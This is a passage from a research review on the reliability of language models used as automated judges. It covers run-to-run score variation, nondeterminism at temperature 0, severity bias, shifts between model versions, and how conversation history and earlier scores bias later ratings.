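A single model's consistency also depends on the task. Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, had five models score answers from a company's chatbot between 0 and 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, ten times each at temperatures 0 and 1. Completeness scores varied most, possibly because the instructions left the models to decide what a full answer would contain. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had repeated 94% of its scores in the earlier test, was one of the five. Here its scores varied noticeably even at temperature 0, and its completeness scores varied more at temperature 0 than at temperature 1. Some of the variation may have come from the software, which miscalculated scores when models broke the required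 output format.

Scores can also vary much more on some questions than on others, which an average doesn't show. At temperature 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave most of Lau's answers the same accuracy score every time, but on a few questions its score switched between 0 and 1, the lowest and highest possible. Yagubyan found a similar pattern when the judges chose the better of two answers. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that question. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but on one question 56% of verdicts differed. The share could exceed half because the judges could also declare a tie. A vote of 11 runs was enough, on average, to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability, but for the least stable half of the questions, even 50 runs were not enough.

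Averaging over many items reduces the noise in a benchmark's overall score, but it doesn't help a student who gets one score for one essay. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini repeated its judgments ten times on 200 items per task. The uncertainty in the average scores was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

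Verdicts and rankings can look unstable even when the underlying scores barely change. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) asked a model how likely it was that each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem was correct. When they repeated the request, the probability typically changed by less than 0.01, but the median rank correlation between the two runs was only 0.40, where 1 means the same order. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so there was little to rank. In a typical group of four, the two closest probabilities differed by less than a billionth, so a tiny change could reverse their order. Low agreement on MT-Bench therefore doesn't show that the same judges' numeric scores would vary by several points.

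No experiment has varied the task, scale, temperature, model and spread of items separately, so the contribution of each to run-to-run variation is unknown. Anyone trying to detect a context effect has to measure that variation with their own judge on their own items.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same score

The *temperature* controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. The model first computes a raw number $z_i$ for each possible token, and the software then divides these numbers by the temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

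$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the probabilities of scores of 5, 6 and 7 are 0.15, 0.50 and 0.35 at temperature 1, they become about 0.06, 0.63 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5. Temperature 0 amounts to greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely score, in this case 6.

At temperature 0, identical requests should produce identical answers, but on commercial services they often don't. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs of answers ten times at temperature 0. Its verdict was unanimous on 40 pairs, but on the other ten, two runs disagreed about a third of the time. In Yagubyan's experiment, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan suggests that the remaining variation comes from the service, but the experiment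 also shuffled which answer came first, so position bias could explain some of it. Position bias can't explain the disagreements in the Gemini test, because its inputs were identical.

The usual explanation is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A provider's server processes requests from several customers in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The same essay may therefore get very slightly different probabilities when the server is busy.

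These differences usually have no effect, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. If a 6 has a probability of 0.4501 and a 7 has 0.4499, a change in the fourth decimal place can raise the score by a whole point at temperature 0. A judge that writes a comment before its score has many more chances for a near-tie.

Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests to rank ten candidates, then resent them at least 24 hours later after checking that every byte was the same. Only 78 of the rankings matched. The changes were mostly small. Of the other 22 rankings, 11 differed by a single swap of neighbours, and the top candidate stayed the same in 95 of the 100. The wait did not cause the changes, since median agreement in a follow-up was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. Median agreement ranged from 74% to 88% across four providers in three jurisdictions.

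Zhu and Zhang could not inspect the providers' servers, so their results are consistent with the batching explanation but do not prove it. They also ran a model on their own server, with software designed to make results independent of the batch. This helped when the server had few requests to handle, but disagreement rose more than eightfold when they sent it many at once. None of the information the commercial services returned with each answer predicted how stable the rankings would be, so users have to measure the variation that remains at temperature 0.

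### Why averaging does not correct a biased score

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000, at least three times each at temperature 0.7. Run-to-run variation accounted for 7.8% of the variance, a standard deviation of about 43 points. Differences in severity between models accounted for 16.7%, and their disagreements about particular essays for another 14.3%. Nine of the models needed only one score to reach a dependability of 0.80, and the other three needed two. Lowering the temperature to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variance, depending on the model.

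The more serious problem was severity. Llama 3.3 scored the essays 30 points above the human marks on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. If $b$ is a judge's average error and $\sigma$ the standard deviation between runs, the average of $k$ scores has a typical error of:

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}}$$

With a $b$ of 189 and a $\sigma$ of 43, the typical error is 194 points for one score and 191 for the average of three. The typical error can't fall below 189 points, however many scores the teacher averages. The real errors are larger, because the formula leaves out disagreements about particular essays.

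The human marks came from essay-correction websites that did not identify the markers, so they are an uncertain standard. But Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays, each marked by two trained people. On three of the four sets, even the best judge's average of three scores was further from the human marks than the two people's marks were from each other. On the Brazilian essays, correcting each judge's average with 100 human-marked essays reduced error far more than repetition could. The typical error fell from 191 to 160 points, averaged across the judges.

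Repeated runs can't reveal a halo effect either, because the same overall impression may colour the scores every time. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remained between a rater's scores for different criteria after a statistical model had removed the essay's overall quality and the rater's severity. In the comparison planned in advance, the model judges averaged 0.26 on Brazilian essays, and trained people averaged 0.15 on English ones. When both scored the same two sets of English essays on the same criteria, the judges showed less halo than the people. The judges' medians were 0.19 and 0.37, while the people's values were 0.36 and 0.47 on one set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the other. The people's values had been between 0.00 and 0.26 before the judges were added to the statistical model, even though the people's scores were the same. The study therefore gives no good evidence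 that judges show either more halo than trained people or less.

In a simpler and more informative test of halo, Sunkavalli asked six of the cheaper judges to score each criterion in a separate request, and the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. A judge's score for grammar may therefore depend on whether the judge also scores the essay's argument in the same reply.

### Comparison with human raters

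There is little evidence on whether people would repeat their own scores more closely than models do. Haldar and Hockenmaier note that their benchmarks contain no second rating by the same person, so they could only compare each model's agreement with itself to the agreement between different people. On MT-Bench, the alpha between people was 0.48, lower than Qwen 3's 0.56 across its own runs but higher than Llama's 0.27. This comparison favours the models, because two people who each score consistently can still disagree with each other.

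Agreement between people does set a minimum for how consistent they must be individually. If two raters' random errors are independent, the correlation between their scores cannot exceed a limit set by their own reliabilities, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$:

$$r_{12} \le \sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}$$

In Sunkavalli's English essays, the correlation between the two trained people's scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.77 across the four sets. If both people were equally reliable, the reliability of each was at least as high as that correlation, and possibly much higher. A single score from most of the model judges had a reliability above 0.80, but on different essays, so this does not show that the models were more consistent than people. Trained people were clearly better at applying a common standard. Their average scores differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the averages of the most lenient and most severe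 model judges differed by 15% to 33%.

### Changes between versions and over time

Hong and colleagues conclude from their three matching runs that any later change in the scores must reflect a real change in what fans write. That doesn't follow, because the provider can change the model in the meantime. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays, and the average score changed every time:

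| Upgrade | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two exams would lower a school's average score by 13% of the scale even if the essays were equally good. The school couldn't detect this from the correlation with human marks, which was 0.51 for the older version and 0.53 for the newer one. Sunkavalli had also planned to test whether upgrades change severity without affecting another common measure of agreement with human marks, but that measure changed in four of the five cases. It also changes when all the scores shift together, so this result doesn't show that the new versions ranked the essays differently.

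Staying on one version avoids these jumps only while the provider still offers that version. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the study. The comparisons also can't separate the effects of the models from those of the software that served them, because all the models ran on Amazon's platform.

Users of ordinary chatbots have even less control. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) asked five chatbot configurations to rate 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. Each configuration rated the whole list twice a day for 30 days, always in a new temporary chat. Two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points per action for the Claude and Gemini configurations and by 0.55 for Mistral's. Runs 25 days apart differed by an average of 0.46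 to 0.62 points for Claude and Gemini and about 1.0 for Mistral.

Most of Mistral's increase came from a single event on 27 September 2026, when Mistral moved the account to a new version of its service. The average absolute score fell from 3.20 to 2.50, although Vasilyev had not changed the prompt. The main visible sign of the move was a renamed option. Claude Opus 5's scores moved towards zero on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, then returned to normal. At one of its two effort settings, the average absolute score fell from 2.80 to 2.04 on those days. Vasilyev found no documented cause. Vasilyev picked out the five days after seeing the data, but most of the differences remained statistically significant in a comparison of all days before the release with all days after it.

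Claude Sonnet 5 also behaved differently on six days, when it gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January 2026. On those days it wrote longer comments and gave lower scores to the hypothetical reforms on a second list. Its scores for the presidents' actions barely changed, so a researcher who tracked only those scores would have missed the difference.

Such changes can easily be mistaken for context effects. If a researcher had collected all of Mistral's fresh-session scores before 27 September and collected the scores that followed user praise only later, the praise would seem to have made the scores more moderate. Alternating the two kinds of request throughout the experiment prevents this error.

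Vasilyev's own experiment has a milder version of the problem. The two runs on each day listed the actions in the same order, but the order changed from one day to the next. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than runs on the same day. Vasilyev thinks the new order is the most likely reason, because one more day of news could hardly change the judgment of actions taken months or years earlier. However, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the order from the effect of the news.

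## Do items rated earlier in a conversation change later scores?

Items rated earlier often do change later scores, but experiments disagree about the direction. In some, a judge scores an item higher after weak items, and in others its scores move toward its earlier ones. The paper reporting the largest experiment on language models also seems to state the direction of the effect backwards.

### Fifty student reports in one conversation

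Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had Grok 4.1 Fast grade students' reports on research papers from a graduate software engineering course. For each report, the model received the assignment requirements and a summary of the research papers, and returned a letter grade with comments. The model graded the same 50 reports in fresh sessions, in one running conversation ordered alphabetically by file name, and in another in reverse order. At each point, a running conversation contained everything before it, including the earlier reports, grades and comments. The researchers ran each version three times at temperature 0 and averaged the grades.

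| Comparison | Consistency ICC | p-value for a shift in grades |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sessions and alphabetical order | 0.374 | below 0.001 |
| Fresh sessions and reverse order | 0.511 | below 0.001 |
| Alphabetical and reverse order | 0.532 | 0.151 |

The p-values come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test of whether paired grades tend to differ in one direction. Grades in a running conversation therefore moved systematically up or down, although Zhou and colleagues do not report which way or how far. Shifts common to all grades do not affect the consistency ICC, so its low values mean that the students' order changed too.

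Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain this. When Grok graded all 180 reports from the course three times in fresh sessions, any two runs had an ICC of at least 0.67. An average of three runs should be more reliable than a single run, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the expected value:

$$\frac{3 \times 0.67}{1 + 2 \times 0.67} = 0.86$$

Without a context effect, two sets of averaged grades should therefore agree at about 0.86. With only 50 reports, the 95% interval around 0.374 is wide, roughly 0.1 to 0.6, but still far below 0.86. The comparison isn't exact, because the 50 reports may have differed less in quality than the full 180, which would lower any ICC.

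Zhou and colleagues found no significant average difference between the two orders, and they conclude that the order of the reports matters less for the grades than the presence of a history. But the average can hide an order effect. The fifth report in one order is the 46th in the other. If the judge became slightly stricter with every report, that report would get a lenient grade in one conversation and a strict grade in the other. The class average would stay the same, but the ICC would fall. The published figures fit this pattern, but they don't include the grades by position that would confirm it or rule it out.

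There is weaker evidence that conversation history moved the grades away from human judgment. Zhou and colleagues counted how many of the 12 reports that teaching assistants had graded B or below were in the model's bottom 20%. There were 5 (41.7%) in fresh sessions, 4 (33.3%) in alphabetical order and 3 (25.0%) in reverse order. For the bottom 40%, the number was the same in fresh sessions and reverse order.

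### Twelve models after histories of "yes" and "no"

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores, with 84,088 calls to 12 models. The models answered whether a piece of code was production-ready, whether a forum comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was a healthy choice. Each of the three domains had 21 test items, with seven clearly good, seven borderline and seven clearly bad. Each model judged every item in a fresh session and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers, ten times each at temperature 1. Temkit wrote the earlier answers to be about 90% "no", about 90% "yes" or evenly split.

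The bias score compares the share of a target answer $r^*$ with and without the history:

$$BS = P(r^* \mid \text{history}) - P(r^* \mid \text{fresh session})$$

The target is "yes" after a mostly-yes history and "no" after the other two. A positive score after a mostly-no history should therefore mean that the model said "no" more often. The average score was −0.054, and Temkit concludes that histories pull verdicts towards their prevailing answer and, overall, towards "no" by about five percentage points. The formula implies something else:

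| History | Published bias score | Change in the share of "yes" implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Balanced | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

Other results in the paper support the formula. Temkit lists five forum comments that GPT-4.1 Nano rejected in all ten fresh sessions and accepted in all ten runs after a mostly-no history. Each has a bias score of −1, so a negative score there means a move towards "yes". In a separate test on code, Temkit measured the probability of "yes" directly. In fresh sessions it was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.14 for Llama 3.2 3B, and it rose after both mostly-no and mostly-yes histories.

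If the formula is right, the average of −0.054 has no simple meaning, because it mixes changes in "no" with changes in "yes". Converting all three scores gives an average shift of about nine points towards "yes". The models also said "yes" about six points more often after a mostly-no history than after a mostly-yes one, which is a contrast effect, whereas Temkit's summary describes assimilation.

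The general shift towards "yes" may have been an improvement. A third of the code samples were meant to be clearly good, so GPT-4.1 Nano's 0.13 in fresh sessions looks too strict. In Temkit's histories, bad code was rejected and good code was approved, which could have shown the model what "production-ready" was supposed to mean. Checking this would require comparing the accuracy of the verdicts with and without a history.

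In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and conversation history, the model's most common answer differed from its most common answer in fresh sessions. Chance can explain only a small part of this, because the model had given the same answer in every fresh session in about 88% of the observations that Temkit could classify.

Also, 7.09% of the responses contained no readable "yes" or "no". Most of these came from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, which often gave conditional answers such as "This depends on...". Temkit recalculated the effect twice, filling in every missing answer first to make the effect as small as possible and then to make it as large as possible. The standardised effect (the average bias score divided by its standard deviation) was originally −0.17. It became −0.025 in the first case and −0.32 in the second. At −0.025, the average bias score would be less than one percentage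 point if the standard deviation stayed the same. Both extremes are unlikely because every missing answer would have to shift the effect in the same direction, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The average bias score was −0.135 for items on which a model's answers had varied most in fresh sessions, −0.092 for items on which they had varied less, and −0.041 for items on which they had never varied. Temkit also reports a correlation of 0.47 between a model's uncertainty about an item and the absolute size of the shift. That figure is less convincing, because noise alone would produce a correlation. Even with no context effect, two sets of ten runs will differ by about 18 points on average if a model says "yes" half the time, but won't differ at all if it always says "yes".

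The shift in verdicts was no larger after 50 turns than after 5. Temkit did not test shorter histories, so most of the effect may come from the first one or two turns. Temkit also measured the probability of a "yes", which for Llama kept rising between 5 and 50 turns, by 0.04 after mostly-no histories and 0.13 after mostly-yes ones.

Temkit also claims that the position of the biased turns doesn't matter, but the test can't show whether it does, because the biased turns had no visible effect of their own. GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B judged code after 50 turns, of which five were biased towards "no" and 45 were balanced. The bias score was −0.36 with the biased turns at the start, −0.39 with them at the end and −0.38 with them spread out. After 50 balanced turns with no biased block, the scores on the same code were −0.30 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.45 for Llama, an average of about −0.38.

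Temkit also had three small models judge all 21 items of a domain in one conversation, so the history consisted of their own answers. When the good items came first and the bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by position 14. An unbiased judge would produce the same rise because the last third of the items are bad, as Temkit acknowledges in an appendix, but its main text attributes the rise to the models' own accumulating answers. Compared with fresh sessions, this order had an average bias score of −0.015, which was not significantly different from zero, although opposite shifts may have cancelled out. An order that mixed good and bad items scored −0.116. Temkit recommends mixing when fresh sessions are too expensive, but in this test the mixed order moved the average further from the fresh-session verdicts.

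### Relevance scores after good and bad passages

Contrast had already appeared in an earlier experiment with numeric scores. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, asked four models to score how well passages answered a search query, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (contains the exact answer). They placed the same passages, which human assessors had given a 2, after either highly relevant or irrelevant ones. The model scored the whole batch in one reply. Averaging the published results for the ten queries gives:

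| Model | After 4 highly relevant passages | After 4 irrelevant passages | Gap | Gap with 8 earlier and 8 later passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | +0.49 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 1.67 | +0.59 | +0.77 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | +0.39 | +0.13 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | +0.39 | −0.05 |

The instructions defined every score, so the earlier passages should have made no difference. Chen and colleagues call the effect *threshold priming*, after a 2013 experiment by Falk Scholer and colleagues in which human assessors also scored documents higher if they had started with poor ones. On one query, about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-3.5 gave the same passages an average of 0.61 after eight highly relevant ones and 1.84 after eight irrelevant ones. For Llama 2 70B, the effect disappeared or slightly reversed in longer batches. The models never scored the passages in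 a fresh session, so the experiment can't show whether the relevant passages lowered the scores, the irrelevant ones raised them, or both.

A follow-up, *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), tried to reduce the gap by giving GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models a personality. It counted how many of eight batch designs had a smaller gap with each personality than with the default prompt. An agreeable personality reduced the gap in all eight designs for both Llama models but in none for GPT-3.5, while a calm one reduced it in six for every model. This is weak support for using personalities as a remedy, because an instruction with no real effect would be expected to reduce the gap in about four designs by chance, and the study does not report the size of the reductions or whether the scores became more accurate.

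### Earlier questions and earlier talk

Earlier answers about the same item can also affect a judge. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave nine models a ten-question survey about 70 social media comments. It normally starts with the comment's sentiment and ends with severe questions, such as whether it calls for genocide. They then reversed the order. To compare the two versions, they used a *Rasch model*, which relates the odds of choosing one answer over the next milder one to four quantities:

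$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta$ is how hateful the comment is, $\delta$ is how much hatefulness the question requires, $\tau_k$ is the threshold for answer $k$, and $\alpha$ is the rater's reluctance to find hatefulness. Reversing the order of the questions raised $\alpha$ for most models. The increase was significant for Grok 4.1, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B, which had the lowest scores on a general index of capability. The odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.31 for MiniMax and 1.84 for GPT-OSS. If GPT-OSS had been equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers, its chance of choosing the more hateful one would fall from 50% to 35%.

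The reversal may have had an effect because a judge that first answers that a comment does not call for genocide keeps giving mild answers, or because the comment looks mild compared with genocide. The first explanation resembles the halo effect between criteria scored in one reply, which *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) also found. Sachdeva and Boudol collected only one set of answers per comment in each order, so their data don't show how much $\alpha$ would change by chance if the original order were repeated.

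Scores can drift even when the conversation contains no earlier ratings of other items. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026), five models played patients in a nine-question interview and filled in a standard questionnaire after the third, sixth and ninth answers. The interviewer followed a script and expressed no opinions. Between the third and ninth answers, four models' average symptom scores rose by 0.08 to 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 6. GPT-OSS's average fell by 0.09 points, which was not significant. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the part of the questionnaire about restricting food rose by 0.74 points.

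The interviewer's manner was neutral, but every block of the script was about food, and some questions were directly about urges, rules and coping strategies. In a control test without any patient role, a similar set of food-related prompts was enough for Gemini to score 5.45 out of 6, so the drift can't be attributed to the conversation's length alone.

A higher questionnaire score may mean that the patient the model was playing had changed, rather than that the model had begun to score more harshly. Haase and colleagues had other models rate each part of the interview separately. For Gemini and DeepSeek, those ratings rose along with the questionnaire scores, which suggests that the later answers described more severe symptoms. For GPT-5.4, the ratings fell while the questionnaire scores rose.

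### Human raters and the problem of a moving scale

People's ratings also depend on what they have just rated. Clinicians in Yeates and colleagues' experiment showed contrast, while the examination markers studied by Zhao and colleagues showed assimilation. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) reports contrast in ratings of circles. Fifty online workers saw ten circles one at a time and rated each from 1 to 10 for its size relative to the whole set. The last five were the same large circles for everyone. Their ratings averaged 8.99 among workers who had first seen five small circles and 6.78 among workers who had first seen the same large ones.

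Much of that difference was correct, because the instructions asked for relative ratings. The large circles belong in the top half of a set that includes five small ones, so they should ideally average 8, but the ideal average falls to about 5.5 when the set contains only the large circles, each shown twice. GPT-4o's largest gap in the passage experiment was 0.77 points on a scale from 0 to 3, also about a quarter of the range, even though that experiment's instructions defined each score in absolute terms.

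Relative rating causes errors of its own when raters can't revise earlier scores. Wang and Pananjady model the score of the $t$-th item as:

$$y_t = \frac{r_t}{t+1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the item's rank among those seen so far, counting from the worst, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random error. The first item always has rank 1, so without error it gets 1/2, however good it is. Suppose five circles are rated by size, with the smallest first, the three largest next, and the second smallest last. The last circle has rank 2 and gets 2/6, or 0.33, so it scores below the first circle even though it is larger.

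Wang and Pananjady showed 50 workers circles in this order. 25 correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had given scores that contradicted this. Yet for a rater who knows only the items so far and assumes a random order, the model's scores are the guesses at the final ranks with the smallest expected squared error. So even a sensible rater can rank items wrongly if they have to learn the scale as they go. A judge scoring essays in one conversation has the same problem when the user wants marks relative to the class, because it must score the first essays before it has seen the rest.

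### Which explanation is right?

One explanation for context effects is that the model keeps giving answers like those it has already given. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) compares conversations that differ only by a single token in the model's own earlier answer, and shows that this difference can affect the next answer. Most of the influence travels along one direction inside the model, meaning one particular pattern in the numbers the model uses to represent text. Replacing the activity along that direction with its average removed at least 83% of the influence in every model tested, while doing the same to a random direction left the influence largely intact. The pattern's effect on later answers also depends on a model's size and training, so different models may react differently to the same history.

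If the judge were copying earlier scores, later scores should move toward them. In the passage experiment, scores were lower after good passages, which would normally score high, so copying can't explain the result. The better explanation is that the judge compares each item with its neighbours. The difference between Temkit's mostly-no and mostly-yes histories also supports this explanation, if the formula is right.

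Zhou and colleagues suggest a different explanation for their results, that a long history distracts the model from the report it is grading. Temkit's results are some evidence against this, since 50 turns had about the same effect as 5. Temkit also replaced 50 balanced judgments of code with 50 factual questions, such as what the capital of France is. The bias score shrank from −0.30 to −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from −0.45 to −0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B. However, the factual questions were probably much shorter than the code, so the length of the text changed along with its subject.

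An experimenter could separate the three explanations by writing the history and changing one part of it at a time. They make different predictions for the next essay's score:

| Change to the history | Copying | Relative standard | Distraction by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger earlier essays with the same written scores | No change | Lower score | No change |
| Higher written scores for the same earlier essays | Higher score | No change | No change |
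| Unrelated text of the same length | Effect disappears | Effect disappears | Effect remains |

In an ordinary conversation, the first two changes happen together because stronger essays usually get higher scores. Copying and contrast can then partly cancel out, so a small average shift doesn't prove that the history had no effect. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) isolates the effect of earlier scores by varying them while keeping the graded answer the same.

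In the second row of the table, high scores for weak essays may lead the judge to infer that the user wants lenient marking, which would raise the next score without any copying. With yes/no verdicts, reversing the question can help separate copying from leniency. After a history of approvals, a judge that copies the word "yes" should reject more code when the question changes to "Should this code be rejected?", while a judge that has become lenient should reject less. Temkit tried a related test that also reversed the question in the history, but with 21 items per model, the results were too uncertain to show whether the judge was repeating the word or the decision.

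The answer format also has to stay the same. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) compares ratings given one at a time in fresh sessions, one at a time with the earlier ratings in view, and all together in a list. It warns that a list may lead a model to spread its ratings across the scale, whatever the items are. A difference between separate and joint ratings therefore doesn't by itself show that the model rates items relative to one another.

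Zhou and colleagues could test some of these predictions with the grades they already have. If the judge grades less reliably as the conversation gets longer, the difference between a report's fresh-session grade and its grade in the running conversation should be larger for later reports in both orders. If the judge grades each report relative to the earlier ones, the difference should instead depend on how good those earlier reports were.

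## Does seeing a previous score change the next one?

A judge often receives an earlier score with the work it is about to rate. A program that repeatedly revises a text may send the judge each draft with the previous draft's score, and a school may ask for a second opinion on an essay that still shows its first mark.

In the main experiment on this question, seeing a failing earlier score lowered the average ratings of seven of the eight models, by up to 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5. It is less clear that the number itself caused the drop, or that the models should have ignored the score.

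### Twenty texts with a random earlier score

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts, five each for summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions. They asked for "competent but not exceptional" work and replaced any text that was uniformly excellent or poor. Eight other models then scored the texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

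Each judge scored every text under three conditions. The first was a fresh session, which served as the baseline. In the second, the prompt also noted that the text was a revision. In the third, the prompt included the revision note, an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a "prior score". The researchers drew this score at random from 0 to just under 4, so it was unrelated to the text's quality. They used only failing scores because, in the system they had in mind, a text that passes never comes back for revision. With 100 runs per condition at each of four temperatures, they made 192,000 requests, of which 185,271 returned a usable score.

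The table compares the full metadata with the fresh session.

| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
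| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

A larger drop in the average score did not always mean a larger drop in the pass rate. Gemma's average fell by only 0.07 points but its pass rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, while Llama 3.2 3B's average fell by 0.25 points and its pass rate by only 3.1 percentage points. A small drop in scores lowers the pass rate most when many scores are just above the pass mark. The two increases at the bottom of the table are within the margin of error.

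The intervals show how much each result depends on the choice of texts. Claude's interval is wide because the metadata affected its scores much more on some texts than on others. Averaged over the judges, scores dropped by only 0.05 points for code review but by 0.28 to 0.34 points for the other three kinds of task. Temperature made little difference. Kapetanovic and colleagues also checked whether scores fell merely because they had started close to 5 and had little room to rise. Where a judge's fresh-session average was between 3 and 4.5, scores still fell by an average of 0.23 points.

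### What in the metadata lowered the scores?

All the earlier scores were failing, so the experiment can't show whether a high score would have raised the ratings. A judge that became stricter whenever it saw any record of an earlier evaluation would have produced the same results. The attempt number also appeared only with the score, and a failing score on a revision implies that someone has already rejected the work.

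The revision note by itself lowered the average score, at least for one piece of creative writing that GPT-4.1 scored at temperature 0. The piece averaged 5.00 in a fresh session, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the full metadata, so the note accounted for almost a third of the drop.

If an earlier score pulls the new rating towards itself, a 1 should lower the rating more than a 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9, and the results differed between two texts. For the creative text, GPT-4.1 in a fresh session gave a 93% probability to 5 as the first digit of its score and 7% to 4. With the metadata, it gave almost 100% to 4, whichever earlier score the metadata contained. They call this pattern threshold-like, in that the presence of the metadata matters but the size of the earlier score hardly does.

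The first digit is too coarse to establish that. GPT-4.1's average with the metadata was 4.36, so many of its scores must have had decimals, and 4.2 and 4.5 begin with the same digit. The decimals could have risen with the earlier score without affecting the measurement.

On the other text, a summary, the researchers measured the complete score. GPT-4.1's rating rose by 0.267 points for each additional point in the earlier score. A simple model of anchoring treats the rating as a weighted average of the fresh-session score $s$ and the earlier score $a$:

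$$\text{rating} = (1-w)s + wa$$

The change from the fresh session is then $w(a - s)$. GPT-4.1's fresh-session average was 4.245 and the four earlier scores averaged 2.475, so a weight of 0.267 predicts a change of 0.267 × (2.475 − 4.245), or −0.47. The actual change was −0.43, so the effect of the earlier scores is enough to explain the whole drop for this summary.

Similar tests on three Llama models add little. Llama 3.2 3B's average score fell by 0.12 points, almost regardless of how high the earlier score was. The metadata barely changed the two larger models' scores, so their results can't show which part of it matters.

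### Reasoning step by step and ignoring the metadata

The researchers tried two remedies on the same summary, again with GPT-4.1. In one, they told the judge to analyse each criterion separately before scoring. In the other, they told it to ignore prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata, explaining that these were only for tracking.

| Added instruction | Fresh session | With metadata | Change | Rise per point of earlier score |
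|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Reason step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Ignore the metadata | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Reasoning made the effect worse and nearly doubled the judge's dependence on the earlier score. The warning removed that dependence, so earlier scores of 1 and 3.9 led to about the same rating. That rating was still almost half a point below the fresh-session score. The size of the earlier score can't explain the remaining gap, so the revision note, the attempt number or the mere presence of a failing score must have lowered the rating.

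How well the warning appears to work also depends on which fresh-session score is used for comparison. The warning raised that score from 4.25 to 4.50, although a fresh session contains no metadata to ignore. Compared with the original 4.25, the warned judge's 4.04 is only 0.20 points too low. One text and one model are not enough to support a general recommendation, and Kapetanovic and colleagues don't make one.

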